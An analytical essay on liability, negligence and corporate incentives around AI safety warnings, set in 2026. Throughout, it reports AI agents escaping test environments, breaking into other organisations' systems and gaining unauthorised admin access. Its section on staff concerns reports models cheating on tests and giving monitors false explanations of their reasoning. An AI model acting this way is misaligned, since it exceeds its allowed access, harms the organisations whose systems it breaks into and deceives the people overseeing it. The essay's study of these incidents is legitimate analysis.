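Whether the delay is worthwhile depends heavily on the engineer's estimate. If the work cut the chance of disaster by only half a percentage point, it would be worth $2.5 billion, so a $3 billion delay would cost more than it was worth, even to society. Unless a manager who declines writes down his reasons, no one else can tell whether he doubted the estimate or declined because strangers would suffer the damage.

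Liability can also raise the company's share of the loss only up to what the company is worth. A company worth $150 billion can pay for at most 30% of a $500 billion loss, however strict the courts are, and liability could not make it pay anything after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

### What the developers gave up

Developers held back work in 2026, and some of the delays were probably expensive. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic announced its own at the end of that month. The Associated Press reported OpenAI's September pause, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* covers a halted release and a November delay.

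| Announced | Company | What it held back | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks; the large run restarted on 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Hacking tests by outside firms, and riskier training environments | Several weeks | The discovery that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests |
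| Late September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | No end date found | Agents had reached the internet from training and probed government websites |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date found | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of a new model | At least six weeks | No specific breach |

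All the training pauses in August and September came after escapes. The halted release is a better example of a company acting on a warning, because KTVU attributes it to safety concerns voiced by OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang three days later, so it could act on one group's concerns while in conflict with another.

Anthropic postponed starting pretraining from November to January to strengthen its security and alignment methods. According to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*, no particular breach prompted the delay, and Amodei said the company might wait longer. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes him calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it in six weeks.

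The sacrifice is probably smaller than that. Anthropic can keep selling its existing models while it waits, and some of the security work protects its own property. Amodei says the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. A thief who exploited one could have cost Anthropic a great deal, so the company keeps more of the benefit of this work than it would from a measure that protected only other people.

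Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest such offering on record. Its managers now see a daily share price, which may fall if they delay a product. The shares rose by more than 10% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise suggests that investors did not mind the delay much. However, the price had dropped the week before, and Reuters reported on 30 November that Anthropic was about to make an announcement about encryption, so one day's trading can't isolate the effect of the delay.

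### What staff told Axios

On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Some believed the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Their technical worries were that reinforcement learning can teach a capable model to cheat on its tests, and that the most advanced models sometimes gave their human monitors false explanations of their reasoning.

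Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* reports that several employees feared executives would choose profit over safety and felt their leaders had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Two dozen anonymous people can't show how common this fear is at companies with thousands of employees. But the fear is reasonable even if the executives are decent people, because the manager in the calculation declined a worthwhile precaution without wishing anyone harm.

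IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reported that an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Both answers leave the decision with the people whose priorities the staff had questioned. A more convincing answer would name a launch that lost money because somebody objected. Anthropic had a similar example. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which summarises the Axios report, mentions that the company had delayed pretraining to strengthen security. If this is the delay that Amodei announced six days later, the Axios report did not cause it, though the same worries among staff may have.

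Anthropic's spokesperson also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since the model that did most of the damage was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. A developer that cancels a release but keeps using the model still faces much of the risk, even though it has given up the revenue.

### Two essays on 30 November

In his essay, Amodei asked Congress to let the government halt the development of models too powerful to contain easily. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. He still considered a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Hours later, Altman and Brockman published an essay calling for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They wrote that even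 perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

By this calculation, a company that would lose $2 billion by delaying alone could gain by delaying alongside its rivals. That could explain why a company would race while asking for laws to slow everyone down, which critics often call hypocritical. Amodei's proposed waiting period is longer than the six weeks Anthropic chose for itself, as one would expect if waiting costs less when everyone does it. His support for three bills to tighten exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment also fits, because a delay costs American companies less if Chinese developers are further behind. But the bills would also protect Anthropic from competition, so his support for them is weak evidence of his motives.

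A company's actions before such a law passes are better evidence. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic could each write the waiting period into their safety frameworks now, on condition that the other does the same. American competition law might limit what the two could agree to privately, but each could publish its own conditional promise.

### What it costs to ignore a warning

A developer that ignores warnings may lose the people who gave them. Anthropic lost an experienced researcher when Coxon left, and OpenAI lost one of the people who had written its safety rules when Robinson left. Nobody has published an estimate of what such exits cost. Either company can afford to replace a researcher, but colleagues who stay may become less willing to report the next problem, a loss that doesn't appear in any accounts.

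Warnings also lead to investigations. On 3 August a coalition of 15 states led by Iowa demanded an explanation of the Hugging Face attack (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In September attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate large AI models, citing the recent incidents and insiders' warnings about the pace of development (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Former staff had therefore influenced law enforcement officials who were independent of the companies.

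Senator Josh Hawley began investigating the breach in September, Axios reported. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the FTC investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Neither inquiry is known to have produced a finding or a penalty, but an investigation still takes up managers' time and can expose emails that a company would rather keep private.

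Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has argued that developers already face a severe threat of lawsuits. He called the civil and criminal liability they would face for damage "incredible", and he did not think fears about AI justified new regulation. Whether he is right depends on how much of the harm a court would make a company pay for, and on what the company knew beforehand.

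### When a warning counts as notice

In a negligence case, the plaintiff must prove that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused damage for which the law gives compensation. Notice means that the company knew of the danger, or had been told of it, before the harm occurred. Notice matters mainly in deciding whether the company took reasonable care, because nobody can guard against a danger they had no way of knowing about.

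In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The precaution in the calculation costs $3 billion and prevents $10 billion of expected harm, so a company that declines it is negligent by Hand's test.

If every victim won full compensation, the company would bear the whole loss and take the precaution out of self-interest. But many victims can't prove which company hurt them, or suffered a loss that the law doesn't cover. For example, after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not recover purely financial losses in negligence. A shop that closed for a week because an AI agent had brought down its payment provider might have the same difficulty.

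The law can treat a company as knowing about a hazard even if nobody warned it. In *Ortega v. Kmart* (2001), a shopper slipped on a puddle of milk, and nobody knew how long it had been there. California's Supreme Court held that if the store had not inspected the aisle within a reasonable time, a jury could infer that the milk had been there long enough for staff to find it. A developer that never checks its test environments may therefore be in no better position than one that checks and finds a flaw.

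A warning is good evidence of notice if it identifies the hazard and arrives in time for the company to act. The emails from the two OpenAI employees appear to meet both conditions, because they described poor monitoring of tests months before agents escaped from one. The alert of 27 June was more specific. The on-call staff who handled it were not executives, but courts usually treat what employees learn in the course of their jobs as known to the employer.

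The sender's resignation makes no legal difference. If Robinson wrote to OpenAI that a named test environment had an open route to the internet, the company would have notice of it. A post on X could also give notice if the plaintiff proved that someone responsible had read it.

A general forecast gives a plaintiff a much weaker case. Irving's estimate of a 50% chance of catastrophe doesn't identify a precaution that a developer has left out. The obvious response would be to stop building advanced models, and few juries would find that every reasonable company would have done so. Coxon's remark that people don't carefully check AI-written code is more useful to a plaintiff, who could cite it as notice of that practice if unchecked code later caused an accident at Anthropic.

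Forecasts can still help prove that a company should have foreseen a type of harm. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, noted that OpenAI had itself warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. That would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have imagined such an attack, but a plaintiff would still need evidence about the particular tests.

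Several lawsuits already rely on claims about what insiders said or knew:

- **Florida**, which sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, includes negligence among its ten counts, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General alleges that they disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company about harm to ChatGPT's users.
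- **Michael Lines**, a Californian who says ChatGPT nearly cost him his life, cites Murati's criticism of Altman. His lawyers also write that OpenAI's board fired Altman "over safety concerns", in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).
- **A public interest law nonprofit** sued in September over the Hugging Face attack. It argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, as Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, reported.

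The criticism of Altman would do little to help Lines show OpenAI had notice that a ChatGPT feature could endanger a user. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had not dismissed Altman over product safety, and Murati was describing how he treated colleagues. The nonprofit's claim is closer to what a plaintiff needs, because some employees knew by late May that agents had reached the internet.

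A plaintiff with good evidence of notice must still prove that a precaution would have prevented the damage. OpenAI supplied some proof of that with its October replay, in which a newer monitor caught the escape in time.

### Punitive damages for conscious disregard

Punitive damages punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. In California, a plaintiff can win them by proving malice, oppression or fraud with clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct by someone who acts "with a willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety. A company may be careless in overlooking a danger, but it can't consciously disregard one it doesn't know about. A warning can therefore expose a company to a much more serious claim than negligence.

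When the defendant is a corporation, the plaintiff must also show that an officer, a director or a senior manager with real power over company policy was personally at fault or approved the conduct. A message to an on-call engineer would rarely be enough to show this. The two employees wrote to executives, so their emails could matter a great deal in a private lawsuit if *The New York Times* described them accurately and the recipients were senior enough.

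The best-known example is the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and burn when another car hit it from behind. Ford's managers had seen crash test results and went ahead without inexpensive fixes. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a badly burned boy. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, which an appeals court upheld in 1981. The US Supreme Court has since limited the penalties juries can impose, saying that punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the compensation.

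An executive who investigates a warning and honestly but wrongly concludes that the system is safe has probably not disregarded the danger. The executive's legal position would be much weaker if the only recorded reply was that the tests had to finish on time. Investigating a warning and giving a reasoned reply is therefore good legal protection as well as good practice.

### Directors' duty of oversight

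Shareholders can also sue directors on a company's behalf. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where the main case on oversight is *Caremark* (1996), about a health-care company that had paid doctors illegally for referrals. Under the rules that grew out of it, a plaintiff must prove either that the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting important risks to them, or that they had one and consciously ignored its reports. Either way, the directors must have acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were neglecting their duties, so a clumsy system or a bad decision is not enough.

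Plaintiffs rarely got past the first stage until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had infected customers and killed three people. Managers had received several positive tests for the bacteria, but the board had no food safety committee and did not require managers to report such results. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case continue because safe food was essential to a company that made only ice cream.

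A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Shareholders had alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly, and treated the Lion Air crash as a publicity problem. The judge found these allegations strong enough for the case to proceed, and considered the crash a red flag that the board should have acted on. Ed Pierson's first letter to the directors arrived between the two crashes. The directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting fault. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, so the directors themselves suffered little beyond embarrassment.

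A similar suit against OpenAI's directors would be difficult. They have a Safety and Security Committee, which California's 2025 agreement on the company's restructuring requires, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A plaintiff would probably have to show that specific warnings reached the directors and that they knowingly did nothing. The staff complaints that reportedly reached the board were mostly about theft.

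The directors could also cite a 2022 ruling about SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to get into its customers' systems. The board had gone about two years without a briefing on cybersecurity, but the judge dismissed the case because the directors had not allowed the company itself to break the law. OpenAI's position is weaker in one respect, because its own agents broke into other people's systems, while SolarWinds was the victim of a crime.

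Anthropic's directors get quarterly updates on reported breaches, which would make it harder for them to claim after an accident that they knew nothing. Because of the listing, many more people could also sue, although shareholders can normally do so only over conduct that took place while they held shares.

A listed company must also be careful about what it tells investors. Anthropic's prospectus included "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware. Such a disclosure doesn't protect a company that describes a danger as merely possible when it has already occurred. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for doing this with a privacy flaw. An internal warning about a specific defect could be important evidence in such a case.

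### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. It was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to a Reuters story in Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. He had announced a formal investigation in September and then served a subpoena. The 31-page complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and allows for 100 more defendants.

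The state alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other people's systems without permission. It also alleges a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's rights or safety. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe tests outweighs their social value, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported.

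In its complaint, California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing", as quoted in KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). This is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The cases are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, and nobody has confirmed that each involved an attack, though Attorney General Bonta could suggest otherwise by calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Some may have been as minor as an agent opening a forbidden website. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the date and a description of each case.

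Some of the other incidents in the complaint are serious. The state alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

Bonta relies heavily on what OpenAI knew. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office called the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company had chosen to test models it knew were dangerous, and to do so in a flawed environment. CBS News reports the allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. In a newsletter quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, Bonta wrote that the company "disregarded red flags". The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking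 up about safety. News reports of the complaint do not mention the two employees' emails to executives, though these emails would be more direct evidence of what OpenAI knew than a missed alert.

The state may not need to prove knowledge for every part of the case. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it can show that a statement was likely to deceive the public without proving that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. For public nuisance, knowledge can be decisive. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. If the court applies a similar standard here, warnings from staff could become central. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, so former employees can add to the evidence.

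The state wants a court order that would make OpenAI test and develop its models safely. It also wants the company to return money gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, both defendants together would owe

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000,

which would not influence a decision about a $3 billion delay. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements separately. In a case about the marketing of surgical mesh, California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson because the courts counted some 240,000 violations. Even so, the order to change OpenAI's testing could cost the company more than the penalties, since it might delay every new model.

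OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state appeared to be singling out the company over a problem that every major developer had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But the state complains, in a passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. The subpoenas and OpenAI's replies would show whose description is fairer.

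Pusateri is right that the problem is common. Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. But showing that other developers had the same problem is a weak legal defence. In a 1932 case, two tugboats without working radios missed a storm forecast and lost their barges. Hand did not accept as a defence that few other tugs carried radios, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI has a better argument if it can show that the precautions it left out would not have stopped the attack, though its own October replay makes that difficult.

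No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

### Whether liability discourages written warnings

A company may prefer that nobody write a warning if a written warning can turn an accident into a case of conscious disregard. For example, suppose the chance of the $500 billion harm is 3% without the precaution and 1% with it. The company would normally pay for 10% of the damage, but 40% if a jury saw that it had ignored a written warning.

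| | Cost of the delay | Expected liability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning on file, no precaution | $0 | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Warning on file, no precaution | $0 | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Warning on file, precaution taken | $3 billion | $0.5 billion | $3.5 billion |

Once the warning is on file, liability works as it should, because the company saves $2.5 billion by taking the precaution. But it would have been $2 billion better off if the engineer had written nothing. Its lawyers might therefore advise staff to raise concerns by telephone, and its managers might let staff know that they dislike long memos. California has accused OpenAI of similar behaviour, alleging that it discouraged staff from speaking up, but has yet to prove it.

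Companies may also fear publishing their own failures. In September, OpenAI adopted a policy of disclosing incidents even when it was unsure that they mattered, and the state used those disclosures in its complaint. Bonta would have had less to quote in a complaint against a rival that didn't track such incidents.

The law already reduces the advantage of having no records. If courts treat a company that avoided warnings as severely as one that ignored them, the total in the top row also rises to $6 billion, and the company has no reason to keep its staff quiet. The Kmart ruling and directors' duty to set up a reporting system bring the law closer to this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous channel. A company that expects a lawsuit must also keep the relevant documents. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that the 15 states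 told OpenAI in August to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face attack.

California also protects companies that fix a problem after an accident, because a plaintiff generally can't use the repair to prove negligence. Legislators could do something similar for warnings by reducing penalties for a company that had investigated a concern promptly and recorded its reasons. Some companies would respond with worthless paperwork, so a court would have to check whether the investigation was real. Stubben and Welch's study of company hotlines suggests that managers may overestimate the danger of having warnings on file.

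Investigators can discourage warnings too. Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI seeks the names of employees who raised safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The state has a good reason to ask, because those employees could testify about what their managers knew. But an engineer who expects her name to be recorded in a government file, and perhaps seen by her employer's lawyers, may decide to say nothing. Alabama could establish much of what OpenAI knew from each warning's text, date and recipient's job title. It could then ask the senders, through a lawyer independent of OpenAI, whether they were willing to be named.
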